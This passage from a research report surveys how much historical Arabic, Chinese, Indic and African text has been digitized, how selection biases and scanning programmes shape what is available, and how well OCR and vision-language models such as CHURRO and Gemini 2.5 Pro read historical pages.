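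Researchers still often describe the corpus as having about 1.5 billion words, and *Automatic Classification of Arabic Literature into Historical Eras* (Alhathloul and Ahmad, 2026) is one example. That number matches the first open release, from 2019, and counts some books more than once. KITAB's *First Open Access Release of Our Arabic Corpus* gives 1.52 billion words for all digital versions of its texts, but only 756 million for 4,288 distinct titles. The new total of 2.31 billion also counts some books more than once. OpenITI (2026) has since released a set with one version of each work, and the download is about half the size of the full one. If file size is a fair guide, the distinct Arabic works have a little over 1.1 billion words.

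The size of the digital Arabic corpus overstates how much distinct text it contains, because Arabic scholars quoted one another at length. KITAB compared 4,260 books in the corpus and found that in a quarter of them, more than half of the words matched a passage in another book. This quotation makes moral views harder to date. If a fifteenth-century commentary quotes a ninth-century saying about freeing slaves, a program that counts words by period will treat the saying as fifteenth-century opinion. In a sense the saying was fifteenth-century opinion, since the commentator chose to repeat it, but including quotations makes values look more stable than counting only new writing would.

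OpenITI dates each book by the year its author died. That may be decades after the book was written, but it is far better than knowing only the dynasty. Earlier collections of classical Arabic mostly had no dates, according to *Shamela* (2016), a paper that turned one of them into a dated corpus.

*Studying the History of the Arabic Language* (2018) names 1800 to 1900 as a period for which OpenITI needed more texts, while Harvard's English books are mostly from 1820 to 1920. The best-covered centuries in the two traditions therefore hardly overlap, which makes it hard to compare, for instance, how English and Arabic writers changed their minds about slavery in the same decades.

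OpenITI's mix of subjects follows from the large, free online collections its founders started with. The most important was al-Maktaba al-Shamila ("the comprehensive library"), usually called Shamela, which an Egyptian programmer known only as Nafiʿ started around 2003 as a personal database of Islamic texts. In 2020, KITAB estimated that about 45% of OpenITI's texts came from Shamela. Other Arabic corpora have drawn on Shamela just as heavily, so comparing results across them is a weaker check than it seems.

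KITAB's *Bias in the OpenITI corpus* (2021) describes Shamela's background. The program first spread on web forums for students of hadith, the reported sayings and deeds of the prophet Muhammad. An early notice on its website allowed users to load books by "the people of innovations", a hostile term for non-Sunni Muslims, only in order to refute them. In 2012 the site displayed a banner for a presidential candidate from the Salafi movement, which seeks to return to the practice of the first Muslims. Most of the books were about religion, especially hadith and the Qurʾan, and the original collection had almost no poetry, which many Salafis disapprove of.

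The early collection was less uniform than this suggests. Four websites together supplied more than 90% of its texts in 2006. One was Shiʿi, and the largest supplier was a general library of Arabic heritage that an Emirati poet had set up. OpenITI's editors have also tried to correct the imbalance by adding smaller collections and digitizing some missing texts themselves. In 2021, 4,290 of the corpus's 5,104 distinct works came from Shamela and two other large collections. The corpus has grown by more than three quarters since then, so Shamela's share may well be smaller now.

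The corpus still contains almost no unedited manuscripts. The 2025 release is the first to include transcriptions of handwritten material, such as letters and administrative documents. These transcriptions total 101,336 words in several languages, out of 2.35 billion words in the corpus.

### Canons and the moral content that remains

The Qianlong emperor commissioned the Siku quanshu, or "Complete Library of the Four Treasuries", a huge manuscript collection that his scholars completed in 1782. According to Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, governors and private collectors sent in more than 10,000 books. The editors copied about a third of them into the collection and kept only summaries of the other 6,793.

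They considered most of these unimportant, but objected to the ideas in others. One of those was *A Book to Hide*, in which Li Zhi, a sixteenth-century critic of conventional morality, praised a widow for eloping with a man of her choice. Officials also used the search for books to find and destroy works they thought hostile to the dynasty.

The court's choices still affect AI training. The developers of SikuBERT and SikuGPT, two language models for classical Chinese, trained them further on the Siku quanshu. The larger Xunzi model's training corpus of 4 billion characters also includes it. The Siku quanshu contains few defences of a widow's freedom to remarry, so a model that learned about Chinese views of marriage from it alone might present the preferences of one eighteenth-century court as Chinese opinion across two thousand years.

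This bias is unusually easy to study because the editors left a list of the works they rejected. A Chinese press reprinted 4,508 of these works in 1997 and added more in 2001 and 2025. The reprints are photographic, so they provide page images rather than text. Transcribing them and adding them to the training text would directly test how much the editors' selection changes a moral trajectory.

The state still sets priorities through its national plan for ancient books, *2021—2035年国家古籍工作规划*, which calls for "socialist core values" to guide the work. China's priority projects under the plan include a fifteenth-century imperial encyclopedia, the manuscripts from the Dunhuang caves and a national digitization programme. Works outside these priorities may wait longer for an editor, and so for inclusion in the databases that draw on modern editions. However, the plan contains no instruction to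 leave out texts with unwelcome views, and the Dunhuang manuscripts include contracts and letters as well as scripture.

Private religious enthusiasts have probably done more than any single government to digitize Arabic texts, and their interests affect what a program can find. If a program traced attitudes to wine in Shamela's original collection, which has almost no poetry, it would find steady condemnation, because works of hadith and law condemn wine. A historian of Baghdad's court culture would find that result absurd, because a long tradition of Arabic poetry celebrates wine. The poems are also digital, and Alhathloul and Ahmad used a separate public dataset with about 1.8 million verses by 3,701 poets, from before Islam to the present. The gap here comes from selection, and researchers could close much of it by combining the two corpora.

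The choice of sources also determines which religious communities are represented. In 2021, 56% of the works that OpenITI took from the Shia Online Library were in neither of the other two large collections, and most of these were on specifically Shiʿi subjects. Without that library, a model's evidence about Shiʿi ethics would come largely from Sunni writers.

Works that no one has printed are harder to recover. Schmidtke observes that some Muslim scholars kept copying books by hand into the twenty-first century, partly to evade censors, who could control printing but not copying. A corpus made from printed editions is therefore likely to miss some views that people found risky to publish. Other works may be permanently lost. Militants attacked manuscript collections in Timbuktu in 2013 and libraries in Mosul in 2015, and others have attacked the libraries of the Zaydis, a Shiʿi community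 in Yemen.

It is hard to say how far OpenITI's religious emphasis misrepresents the tradition. Religious scholars wrote a large share of premodern Arabic books, so a faithful sample would also contain a lot of hadith and law. Nobody knows the mix of subjects in the surviving manuscripts. KITAB's *OpenITI vs Fihrist part 1* acknowledges that the corpus isn't statistically representative and never can be.

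### Chinese, Arabic and English compared

The units in this table differ from cell to cell, so readers can compare rough scale but not exact ratios. The English figures come mainly from the large American libraries.

| Stage | Chinese | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving | Xia and colleagues (2026): about 210,000 works. Keji Shenghuo (2021): over 2.7 million copies in China | Unknown. Schmidtke (2022): 740,000–800,000 manuscripts in Turkey, Iran and Yemen, in several languages | Total unknown |
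| Catalogued | Xia and colleagues: 941,708 published census records (2024) | Total unknown. Schmidtke: about 400,000 Arabic and Persian manuscripts in Iran's joint catalogue (2011) | Total unknown. Riddell and Bassett (2020) had a complete list of British novels for 1838 |
| Scanned | Wang (2026): 161,000 items | Total unknown. Schmidtke (2022): some ten million pages on one website | HathiTrust and California Digital Library (2025): nearly 10 million volumes, if 51% of the library is English |
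| Transcribed | Xia and colleagues (2026): 5 billion characters in the largest collection | KITAB (2025): 2.31 billion words, including duplicate versions | Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025): 106 billion tokens from Harvard alone |
| Dated | Liu (2026): at best a dynasty in the open collections. Commercial databases unknown | OpenITI (2025): by the author's year of death. Share with a known year of writing unknown | Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025): 68% of Harvard's volumes, all languages together |
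| Open to download | Liu (2026): 1.51 billion characters. Rights in the modern editions unknown | OpenITI (2025): the whole corpus. Rights in the modern editions unknown | Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025): about half of 983,004 volumes, for noncommercial use |

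## How much Indic and African historical text is digital, and the programmes that scan it

India's culture ministry recorded 22.5 million manuscripts in a national survey between March and June 2026. By August, about 800,000 Indian manuscripts had been scanned, but only about 250 had gone through every stage up to machine-readable text. These figures appear in The Week's *India’s manuscript mission needs a faster pace, says parliamentary panel* (2026), which covers a parliamentary committee's report. Nobody seems to have made a comparable count for Africa, where the historical record is held in family libraries, churches, newspapers and European state archives, or survives only through recitation.

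### India's manuscripts

India's government set up the National Mission for Manuscripts in 2003, and it spent two decades mainly listing the manuscripts that libraries, temples and families owned. Its successor, Gyan Bharatam, dates from the 2025 budget and has far more money for scanning. PIB's *Gyan Bharatam Mission* (2025), a paper from the government's press office, defines a manuscript as a handwritten composition at least 75 years old, on a material such as palm leaf, birch bark or paper, with significant historical, scientific or aesthetic value. This definition excludes printed books and administrative records.

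That definition excludes much of what a historian of morals would want. A village council's ruling on whether a widow could remarry would probably count as an administrative record, and nineteenth-century Indian reformers argued about child marriage largely in print. The mission could therefore miss both kinds of source even if it scanned every manuscript in the country.

The table gives figures for the manuscripts at stages from survey to text. The November figures come from *Centre to use AI to digitise and preserve*, a New Indian Express report (Sultan, 2026).

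| Date | Stage | Manuscripts | Source |
|---|---|---:|---|
| September 2025 | Listed by the older mission | 4.4 million | PIB |
| June 2026 | Recorded in the national survey | 22.5 million | The Week |
| August 2026 | Verified and in the national database | 11.6 million | The Week |
| August 2026 | Scanned | about 800,000 | The Week |
| August 2026 | On the public portal | over 390,000 | The Week |
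| August 2026 | Transcribed and machine-readable | about 250 | The Week |
| November 2026 | Reported on the portal | over 12.5 million | Sultan |
| November 2026 | "Published" | 1.153 million | Sultan |

According to the August figures, about 3.6% of the surveyed manuscripts had scans and one in 90,000 had usable text. The survey total is uncertain because half the entries still awaited verification. Earlier official estimates also varied. PIB's paper puts the national total at over five million works in one place and over ten million manuscripts in another. Like China's census, all these figures count physical copies rather than distinct works.

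The last row is hard to reconcile with the others. If "published" means that readers can see the pages, the ministry put more manuscripts online by early November than it had scanned by August. Scanning would have had to run at more than three times the pace the committee found. The figure seems more likely to include catalogue entries without images, though the ministry may also have added libraries' existing scans.

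The number of scanned manuscripts rose from about 350,000 in November 2025 to between 750,000 and 800,000 in February 2026. ThePrint's *Gyan Bhartam Mission has collected 50 lakh manuscripts* (2026) links the rise to "standardised reformatting processes", which suggests that many of the additions were older scans in a new format.

Public access has grown more steadily. The older mission had 140,000 manuscripts on its website, about 75,000 of them free to read, according to India Education Diary's *Ministry of Culture’s Initiative to Safeguard Ancient Manuscripts*. The government told parliament that the new portal had 129,000 in February 2026, according to ThePrint's *Over 7.5 lakh manuscripts digitised under Gyan Bharatam; 45 centres onboarded* (2026). By August it had three times as many. Some press reports mistakenly give the 129,000 as pages, which would make the collection far smaller,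 since a manuscript often has fifty or a hundred pages.

The committee calculated that the mission was processing about 33,000 manuscripts a month and needed 150,000 a month to meet its target of two million by March 2027. At the slower rate, it would not meet its 2031 target of ten million scanned manuscripts until around 2049.

The mission's budget is also small, at 4.9 billion rupees (a little over $50 million) for 2025 to 2031. That is about $5 for each of ten million manuscripts, and it also has to pay for surveys and conservation. Yet the mission has struggled to spend its money. ThePrint reports that by March 2026 it had used only 133 million of the 600 million rupees available.

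Transcription would cost far more than photography. As a rough guide, a typing agency quoted Arnold's Chinese periodicals project $3 per thousand characters. Organiser's *Gyan Bharatam Mission to digitise 50 crore manuscript pages* (2025) reports that the mission plans to digitize nearly 500 million pages. If each page had a thousand characters, typing them all at that price would cost about $1.5 billion, roughly thirty times the mission's whole budget. Indian typists might charge less, but few people can read the older scripts.

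Software will therefore have to do most of the reading, and it needs examples of each script to learn from. One language may appear in several scripts (PIB mentions Sanskrit in Devanagari, Oriya and Grantha). *UniLipi* (2026), which presents a recognition system for Indian manuscripts, drew on public and private collections but obtained only 50 to 600 annotated pages for each of 13 scripts.

### Transcribed Indic text

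Scholars have been typing out Sanskrit texts for decades, mostly from modern printed editions. *SiPaKosa* (Gurursinghe and Jayatilleke, 2026) compares the main collections. GRETIL, a register of electronic texts based in Göttingen, has more than 1,000 editions, mainly in Sanskrit, with some in Tamil, Hindi, Marathi and other languages. The Digital Corpus of Sanskrit has about 650,000 grammatically annotated sentences. Both are open but tiny compared with the body of manuscripts.

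The largest figure for usable Sanskrit comes from *MITRA* (Nehrdich and Keutzer, 2026), which describes training a translation model for Buddhist and classical Asian literature on 4.4 billion tokens. Sanskrit and Pali, the language of the early Buddhist scriptures, made up 20% of the training set, or about 880 million tokens. That is less than 1% of the English in Harvard's collection, and the difference in words is probably larger because tokenizers tend to split Sanskrit words into many pieces. English academic books and translations made up 40% of the set. Nehrdich and Keutzer used no uncorrected text recognition for the Indic material, so scanning more pages would have increased the Sanskrit share only if somebody had also proofread the output.

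These Sanskrit texts contain a lot of explicit moral instruction, but few have precise dates. *Mitrasamgraha* (2026), a dataset of Sanskrit texts with English translations, lists two *dharmasūtras* (early manuals of conduct and law), one dated between 600 and 400 BCE and the other between 600 and 300 BCE. The *Agni-Purāṇa*, a religious compendium, could come from any time between 700 and 1000 CE. With date ranges this wide, a researcher can perhaps compare one era with another but cannot tell whether a change in the rules for widows took 30 years or 300.

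The English half of such a dataset has its own date problem, because Georg Bühler translated both of these manuals in the nineteenth century. A model that learns their moral vocabulary from his English will learn how a Victorian scholar chose to express ancient ideas about purity and sin.

Vernacular collections are smaller still, and some of their files mix text from different periods. *From Vajrayana Tara to Bengali Baul* (2026) used several large Bengali files that contained modern commentary alongside the old verses. Its researchers classified these files by religious tradition and accepted the mixture. This was reasonable for tracing shared vocabulary, but a program measuring moral change would count the modern commentators' opinions as medieval.

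Sinhala, the majority language of Sri Lanka, is better documented than most. A corpus designed to track the language over time has 241,000 words from 185 works, but only 59 documents, totalling 67,000 words, have an estimated date of writing. Gurursinghe and Jayatilleke assembled a collection of Buddhist texts with 9.25 million words in Sinhala and Pali. About three quarters of its purely Sinhala sentences are translations of ancient scripture. A researcher who dated these translations by their language would attribute the ethics of early Buddhism to a much later century.

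Copyright rules shrank that collection further. Gurursinghe and Jayatilleke downloaded 83 old books and kept 16. They excluded scripture they could get elsewhere, books by living authors, and books with incomplete information about the author. Sri Lankan copyright lasts 70 years after an author's death, so an unknown year of death can keep a book out. Librarians could cheaply make some of these books usable by finding the missing dates.

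Tamil has an old literature, and volunteers at Project Madurai have typed and released several hundred Tamil works since 1998. Indian Persian is less well digitized. Persian was the language of the Mughal court and of much administration into the nineteenth century, but OpenITI and Harvard's collection both have relatively little Persian text from India. Large parts of Mughal political and moral thought are therefore easier to obtain for training a model in English translation than in the original.

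### African manuscripts, newspapers and colonial files

Timbuktu, in northern Mali, is the best-known centre of Arabic manuscripts south of the Sahara. Families own most of the city's manuscripts, and a state institute holds another large collection. When jihadist groups occupied the city in 2012, librarians and owners moved most of the manuscripts in trunks to Bamako, the capital. Most estimates of the number they saved exceed 300,000, but a single leaf or a thick volume can each count as one item.

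These libraries contain the kind of evidence that studies of slavery lack. In 1615 Ahmad Baba, a Timbuktu jurist, wrote a legal opinion on which West Africans a Muslim could lawfully enslave. He condemned enslaving free Muslims but accepted enslaving non-Muslims captured in lawful war. Modern scholars have edited and translated this text, so a model could learn from it. Opinions by less famous jurists mostly exist as images or on paper, and without transcription nobody can say whether Ahmad Baba's view was typical or how jurists' views changed over the next two centuries.

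West and East African writers also used the Arabic script for their own languages, including Hausa, Fulfulde, Wolof and Swahili. This writing is known as Ajami. Nana Asma'u, a scholar in the nineteenth-century Sokoto Caliphate in what is now Nigeria, taught women through poems in Fulfulde and Hausa as well as Arabic. Ajami matters for moral history because its authors often wrote for people who knew no Arabic. It is easy to overlook because a cataloguer who reads Arabic but not Hausa may list a Hausa poem under the wrong language or describe it as illegible. Software that identifies languages by their script can also mislabel the language.

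Churches and monasteries in Ethiopia and Eritrea preserve manuscripts in Ge'ez, an ancient language still used in worship. Starting in 1973, Ethiopian scholars and the American Hill Museum and Manuscript Library (HMML) microfilmed more than 9,000 of them. By some guesses, as many as several hundred thousand survive. Many are psalters, liturgies and saints' lives, so even a full transcription would contain more evidence of what the church taught than of how lay people behaved. Exceptions include the *Fetha Nagast*, a law code with rules on marriage and slavery.

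African-language newspapers might be the closest match for the English sources used in studies of moral change, because each issue is dated. The Xhosa paper *Imvo Zabantsundu* began in South Africa in 1884, and the Hausa paper *Gaskiya Ta Fi Kwabo* began in Nigeria in 1939. Some early African newspapers are in commercial databases that university libraries pay for.

The Islam West Africa Collection (IWAC), an online archive with newspaper articles from six decades, shows how much labour digitization can take. IWAC's *Optical character recognition (OCR)* describes how the collection's founder, Frédérick Madore, photographed papers with mobile phones in the early 2010s. Some pictures were so poor that someone had to check the text almost line by line. Staff at first reviewed every article by hand. They switched to Google's Gemini models partly because the archive had grown too large for this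 and partly because ordinary software muddled the columns. The project's examples of corrections are in French, the main language of the press in much of the region. Journalists who wrote in French addressed an educated minority, so the archive is a better record of their opinions than of what Hausa or Mossi villagers thought.

Colonial governments wrote much of the surviving paper about African societies, and they took a good deal of it home. Before independence, British officials shipped sensitive files out of 37 colonies or burned them. The Foreign Office kept the surviving files secret until 2011, when it admitted having them after Kenyans detained in the 1950s sued in London. The files are now at the National Archives in Kew, so a Kenyan historian may need a visa and a plane ticket to read how officials described a Kenyan village. French colonial records are in Aix-en-Provence.

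Digitizing these files would quickly add a lot of text with known dates, since clerks typed many of them in English or French. It could also make a model's representation of African values less accurate. An official's report on "native custom" is evidence of what the official believed, or wanted a superior to believe. If such reports are the only text with known dates about a society, a model will tend to learn that society's morals from the officials who governed it.

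### Oral tradition

Many societies taught right and wrong mainly through proverbs, epics, songs and the rulings of elders, and wrote down little or none of it. A text-based measure has no data on such a society until someone records these teachings, and the first record often comes from a missionary, an anthropologist or a colonial court.

Better scanning cannot settle the date of a text that comes from oral tradition. Griots, the hereditary reciters of West Africa, tell the epic of Sunjata, who founded the Mali Empire in the thirteenth century. The historian D. T. Niane published a famous version in 1960, based on the words of one griot. Dating this text to 1960 treats values passed down over many generations as modern, while dating it to the thirteenth century assumes that no griot changed the story in seven hundred years. The text probably mixes older and newer values, but researchers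 cannot tell the proportions from the text alone.

Oral transmission can preserve a text's wording closely. Indian priests memorized the Vedas, the oldest Sanskrit scriptures, using elaborate techniques to prevent errors. *Mitrasamgraha* dates one of the Vedas to between 1200 and 1000 BCE, long before anyone is likely to have written it down. An old date can be right for an oral text if independent evidence shows that reciters kept the wording fixed, but such evidence is rare for epics and proverbs.

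Writing also changed the societies it recorded. Ghosh's *Recovering knowledge commons for the global south* describes the Malabar coast, in what is now Kerala, where property belonged to large households that traced descent through women. British administrators demanded land records and transfer through male heirs. The households broke up, and the ritual performances they had paid for, such as Theyyam, declined. The documents a historian would now digitize therefore helped weaken the older custom. A model trained on them might detect a turn towards male inheritance, but it would have little evidence of what people had valued before or how many accepted the change willingly.

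An Indian parliamentary committee has proposed recording endangered languages and oral traditions. Recordings of elders could preserve proverbs and songs that would otherwise disappear, but they are limited as historical evidence because they capture what people say in 2026. Someone who recites a grandmother's sayings about marriage, for example, has chosen which ones to remember.

### Who scans, and who keeps the copies

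The British Library's Endangered Archives Programme, funded by the charitable fund Arcadia, has given grants since 2004 to teams that photograph vulnerable archives in the countries where they are held. The originals stay in the country, an institution there receives a set of the images, and the British Library keeps another set and puts it online. Grants for large projects run up to about £150,000. They pay for cameras, staff and lists of contents, but not usually for transcription. The programme's projects have included photographing Wolof Ajami manuscripts in Senegal.

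HMML, at a Benedictine abbey in Minnesota, began in 1965 by microfilming European monastic libraries. It now supplies partners with equipment and training. Local staff photograph the manuscripts, and the owners keep the originals and a digital copy. Its partnership in Mali has photographed manuscripts from Timbuktu since 2013. HMML catalogues the manuscripts, so a researcher can find a treatise on marriage by title or subject, but most of the collection has no transcribed text.

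India's mission relies on institutions within the country. It had 45 centres by April 2026, including the Bhandarkar Oriental Research Institute in Pune and the Khuda Bakhsh library in Patna. Owners can keep their manuscripts, and the government offers certificates of authenticity and a share of revenue to those who allow scanning.

| Programme | Who scans | Originals and copies | Output | Money | Text |
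|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gyan Bharatam | Indian libraries and institutes | Owners keep originals; the ministry runs a central repository | About 800,000 manuscripts by August 2026 | A little over $50 million for 2025–31 | About 250 manuscripts |
| Endangered Archives Programme | Grant holders and local teams | Originals stay in the country; copies there and in London | More than ten million images | Up to about £150,000 for a large project | Little |
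| HMML | Local staff, with HMML's equipment | Partners keep originals and copies; HMML keeps a copy | Several hundred thousand manuscripts, including microfilm | Total unknown | Little |
| Islam West Africa Collection | A historian and collaborators | Online archive; custody of the originals varies | Newspaper articles from six decades | Total unknown | Automatic, with early text checked by hand |

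These programmes have so far had little effect on language models because hardly any of the grants covered converting images to text (see the output and text columns). Their founders wanted to save objects and let scholars read them, and images are enough for that.

Local projects are smaller but can finish more of the work. Assam has put 1,121 manuscripts (118,000 pages) online for anyone to read, according to The Sentinel's *Assam IT Department, AMTRON launch digital archive to save centuries-old xaasi-paat manuscripts*. The Indian Awaaz's *National Institute of Ayurveda gets digital copies of 79 rare manuscripts* (2026) reports that a family of traditional physicians in Kerala gave a national medical institute digital copies of 79 manuscripts in December 2026. Bihar has identified more than 800,000 manuscripts and approved 62 million rupees to conserve and digitize them, according to The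 Pioneer's *Bihar identifies over 8 lakh manuscripts for digitisation* (2026). That is less than a dollar per manuscript, so it can presumably cover only a fraction of them.

India can recover some of the material only through agreements with other countries. Its Ministry of Culture has identified relevant collections in 54 institutions across 23 countries. In October 2026 it signed a memorandum with the French national library (India Education Diary, *Ministry of Culture signs MoU with Bibliothèque nationale de France*, 2026). The parliamentary committee suggested that holders exchange digital copies, reassemble scattered manuscripts digitally, and return originals where possible.

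To supply the missing text, the committee also proposed a website called Akshar Mitra, where members of the public would check what software had read. Two volunteers would check each page independently, and a third person or a scholar would settle any differences (Sultan, 2026, *Parliament panel suggests reading workforce, script recovery plan for Gyan Bharatam Mission*). University departments would supply further readers. Two checks per page is a sensible safeguard, but 500 million pages would require a billion checks, or a thousand from each of a million volunteers. The scheme could work much sooner if the committee chose a smaller set first, such as dated legal and ethical texts.

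### Does digitization extract a community's heritage?

Ghosh argues that scanning can reproduce the inequality it is supposed to repair. Archives in poorer countries lack money, so they accept funding from institutions in richer ones. An Indian archive receives a copy of the images, but India has no single platform for reading them, and an Indian scholar may still have to travel to the archive to see images that scholars abroad can open at their desks. In Ghosh's view, foreign-funded scanning helps preserve the paper originals but seldom improves access for local researchers.

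Families who own manuscripts have more at stake when the scans are used to train AI. A historian who reads a family's manuscript usually cites it and may send the family a copy of the book. A company that trains a model on ten million pages keeps the model, can charge people to use it, and is unlikely to know which family's pages mattered. Families may also consider some texts unsuitable for outsiders, such as ritual instructions meant for initiates.

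The nationality of whoever holds the scans is only part of the problem. MIDF, an Indian foundation that wants to make manuscripts "AI-ready", presents them as the world's largest untapped dataset. A village temple might have no more say over a national database in Delhi than over a server in Minnesota. ThePrint lists winning private collectors' trust as a remaining obstacle for India's mission, and some owners may hesitate because they would have little say over the scans.

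Shared custody partly addresses Ghosh's complaint. The Endangered Archives Programme and HMML both leave originals with their owners and provide local copies, which also protect against failures abroad. When a cyberattack in October 2023 disabled many of the British Library's online services for months, an archive with its own copy could keep working. But as Ghosh says, a hard drive in an office does not give people access. Copies help local readers only if somebody pays for a catalogue, a working website and staff. Funders could include several years of these costs in the original grant.

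Consent is harder to get right than custody. Most owners who signed agreements ten or twenty years ago agreed to preservation and research, and few would have thought about language models. The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance issued in 2019, include collective benefit and a community's authority to control data about it. Under those principles, an old agreement to photography would not be enough to permit training. It is also unclear who can consent. The heir to a Timbuktu library can consent to the use of the books, but perhaps not on behalf of the enslaved people named in them. India's committee wants representatives of custodian communities to help write the national scanning standard, which would at least involve them before the large contracts start.

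Restricted licences give owners more control after scanning. Readers of HMML's *DKA 013 00001*, the online record of a manuscript from Thrissur in Kerala, must sign in and may not copy or redistribute images without permission. HMML says its partner institutions generally retain certain rights in the images. India's Traditional Knowledge Digital Library, which describes old remedies and techniques, goes further by giving patent offices access under confidentiality agreements. The committee credits the library with helping to challenge foreign patents involving turmeric and neem, although the US patent office cancelled the turmeric patent in 1997, before the library existed. The case still shows why a searchable record of old knowledge can defend a community as well as expose it.

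These restrictions weaken models of moral change. If the owners of African and Indian manuscripts keep them out of training sets while English books remain freely available, developers will keep learning about human values from the English books. This doesn't give anyone a right to the manuscripts, but when owners decide whether to grant permission, they should be told that refusing affects how future systems represent their community.

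Leaving manuscripts unscanned is also risky. Insects, damp and fire destroy palm leaf and paper, and militants burned manuscripts in Timbuktu in 2013. Some Indian manuscripts have already fused into blocks that nobody can open, and the committee wants a census of them and new methods for reading them. The risk of loss is a strong argument for photographing fragile material soon, even if an owner keeps the scans private for fifty years before releasing them. It is not an argument for putting the images online or training a model on them, so a programme can ask for those permissions separately.

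The committee's proposals treat these permissions differently depending on the source. It recommends an open AI training library of publicly funded images and transcriptions. Anyone could presumably use it, including foreign companies with far more computing power than an Indian university. For collections that cannot leave their institutions, it suggests training models on site without transferring the images. The owner would keep the files, but the trained model could still reproduce passages or be sold elsewhere. An agreement for such training would therefore need to specify who may use the model and who shares in any income from it.

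## Tests of text recognition on historical pages

In a 2025 comparison of recognition systems on historical pages, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 93% on printed English, 93% on printed Hindi and 7% on printed Chinese. It scored 90% on printed Sanskrit but only 16% on Sanskrit manuscripts. Whether a scanned page becomes usable text therefore depends more on its script, its layout and whether it is printed or handwritten than on whether it is non-Western.

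### Why a scanned page may yield no text

Conventional recognition software finds the blocks of text on a page, cuts them into lines, identifies the characters in each line and then joins the results in reading order. A mistake at one stage carries over to the next.

Software has trouble identifying characters in Arabic script. Most letters join their neighbours and change shape with their position in the word, so it is hard to tell where one ends and the next begins. Many letters differ only in their dots, which fade or disappear under stains. Chinese characters are separate, but there are many thousands of them, and some historical variants have no standard computer code. Traditional Chinese pages also run in vertical columns from right to left, so software that expects horizontal lines will scramble the text even if it recognises every character.

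Page layout can also cause errors when software reads familiar letters. IWAC, the West African newspaper archive, found that a leading commercial service often read the characters on a newspaper page correctly but split one article into disconnected blocks. The article wrapped around a photograph, and the service couldn't separate it from an unrelated story beside it. Such errors can affect estimates of moral trajectories because many methods infer a word's meaning from the words near it. If software merges a crime report with a wedding notice, the word "marriage" ends up near words from the crime report. In IWAC's early experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the article boundaries and reading order correctly.

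Text recognition software also needs transcribed pages for training, and few exist for many scripts. The Ottoman Turkish press illustrates the problem and how small a remedy can be. One online library holds about 400,000 pages of Ottoman periodicals from the 1840s to the 1920s, and more than a decade after they were scanned, nobody could search their text. In the early 2020s, researchers transcribed 80 pages from each of two periodicals and used them to train recognition models with Transkribus, a platform for reading historical documents. The character error rates were 5.2% and 7.9%. On sample pages from three periodicals outside its training data, one of the models got 6% to 10% of characters wrong. The rate was lowest for a feminist magazine from 1914, the kind of source a historian of morals would want.

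These models produced modern Turkish in Latin letters, because Turkey gave up the Arabic script in 1928 and few Turks can now read it. The conversion involves some guessing, since a single Ottoman letter can stand for *v*, *o*, *ö*, *u* or *ü*. The software at first turned *amele*, the word for "worker", into the meaningless *imle*. Adding a model of likely Turkish word sequences corrected this error.

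### CHURRO's comparison across languages

Vision-language models are language models that also accept images. They can transcribe a page in one step, using context to identify unclear letters. In *CHURRO*, Semnani, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one on historical pages and compared it with more than thirty other systems.

They first combined 155 existing datasets into a collection of 99,491 transcribed pages, dating from the third century BC to the twentieth century. The pages fall into 46 language clusters, each grouping a language with its older forms. About 85% of the pages are in Latin letters, including German blackletter. Chinese characters account for 5.7%, Arabic script for 3.0% and Indic scripts for 1.0%. The collection includes no language native to Africa.

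Semnani and colleagues then took a small open model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 VL with 3 billion parameters, and trained it on 97,151 of these pages. The training took about 25 hours on 32 high-end processors. For each language with enough material, they kept back 30 printed pages, 30 handwritten pages or both as a final test. They scored each transcription by its similarity to the correct text:

similarity = 1 − (character edits needed ÷ length of the longer text)

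A score of 80% corresponds roughly to a character error rate of 20%. CHURRO averaged 82.3% on print and 70.1% on handwriting across languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the other models, averaged 80.9% and 63.6% and cost 15.5 times as much to run. The table gives percentage scores for selected languages.

| Language | Pages used in training | Qwen before training | CHURRO | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
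| **Print** | | | | |
| English | 2,444 | 82.0 | 91.0 | 93.3 |
| French | 14,588 | 79.9 | 89.6 | 93.5 |
| German | 20,964 | 64.6 | 82.3 | 76.9 |
| Hindi | 94 | 77.9 | 94.6 | 93.2 |
| Sanskrit | 483 | 72.6 | 93.1 | 89.7 |
| Bangla | 2 | 70.0 | 70.9 | 94.5 |
| Chinese | 6 | 0.5 | 6.2 | 6.6 |
| **Handwriting** | | | | |
| English | 3,379 | 67.5 | 84.0 | 80.0 |
| French | 3,567 | 59.2 | 81.1 | 74.5 |
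| German | 2,298 | 51.2 | 83.1 | 73.9 |
| Arabic | 2,307 | 55.0 | 77.5 | 87.0 |
| Persian | 357 | 41.2 | 78.0 | 81.6 |
| Turkish | 177 | 26.7 | 69.1 | 45.7 |
| Chinese | 5,053 | 52.8 | 78.2 | 74.6 |
| Sanskrit | 122 | 0.2 | 21.5 | 15.8 |

The systems do about as well on the printed Indic languages as on the European ones. They all fail on printed Chinese, and even choosing the best transcription of each page from among them gives a score of only 14.4%. Many of these test pages are two-page newspaper spreads with vertical text and irregular article shapes, so the score is a better measure of performance on Chinese newspapers than on Chinese books. Such poor performance is still a problem for research on China's early twentieth-century debates about marriage.

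Training on a modest number of transcribed pages can greatly improve recognition. Training on 177 Turkish pages, including Ottoman pages that the team transcribed, raised the score by 42 points. But after training on 562 pages of handwritten Khmer, the language of Cambodia, CHURRO scored only 25.7%, and it could still barely read Sanskrit manuscripts. India's scanning programme is for manuscripts, so the 93% score on printed Sanskrit is of little use to it.

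These scores are poor evidence for small differences between languages. Thirty pages is a small sample, and one language's pages may be in worse condition than another's. Gemini's higher score on Arabic than on English handwriting doesn't mean Arabic is easier. CHURRO's test pages also come from the same datasets as its training pages, presumably often from the same books and scribes, so it would probably do worse on an unfamiliar archive. The test has no printed Arabic.

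The kinds of error matter as much as the number. Semnani and colleagues examined 50 transcriptions by the untrained Qwen model and found major invented passages in 36% of them and serious reading-order errors in 42%. In the trained model's transcriptions, they found no invented passages and reading-order errors in 16%. One page the untrained model transcribed was from an 1857 Birmingham newspaper, with a report from India in one column and news of the Queen's travels in another. The model could make out only a few words, and it wrote a fluent report that the Queen was leaving for Calcutta to visit the army. A researcher studying British attitudes to empire could easily mistake that report for historical evidence.

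### Arabic manuscripts in 2026

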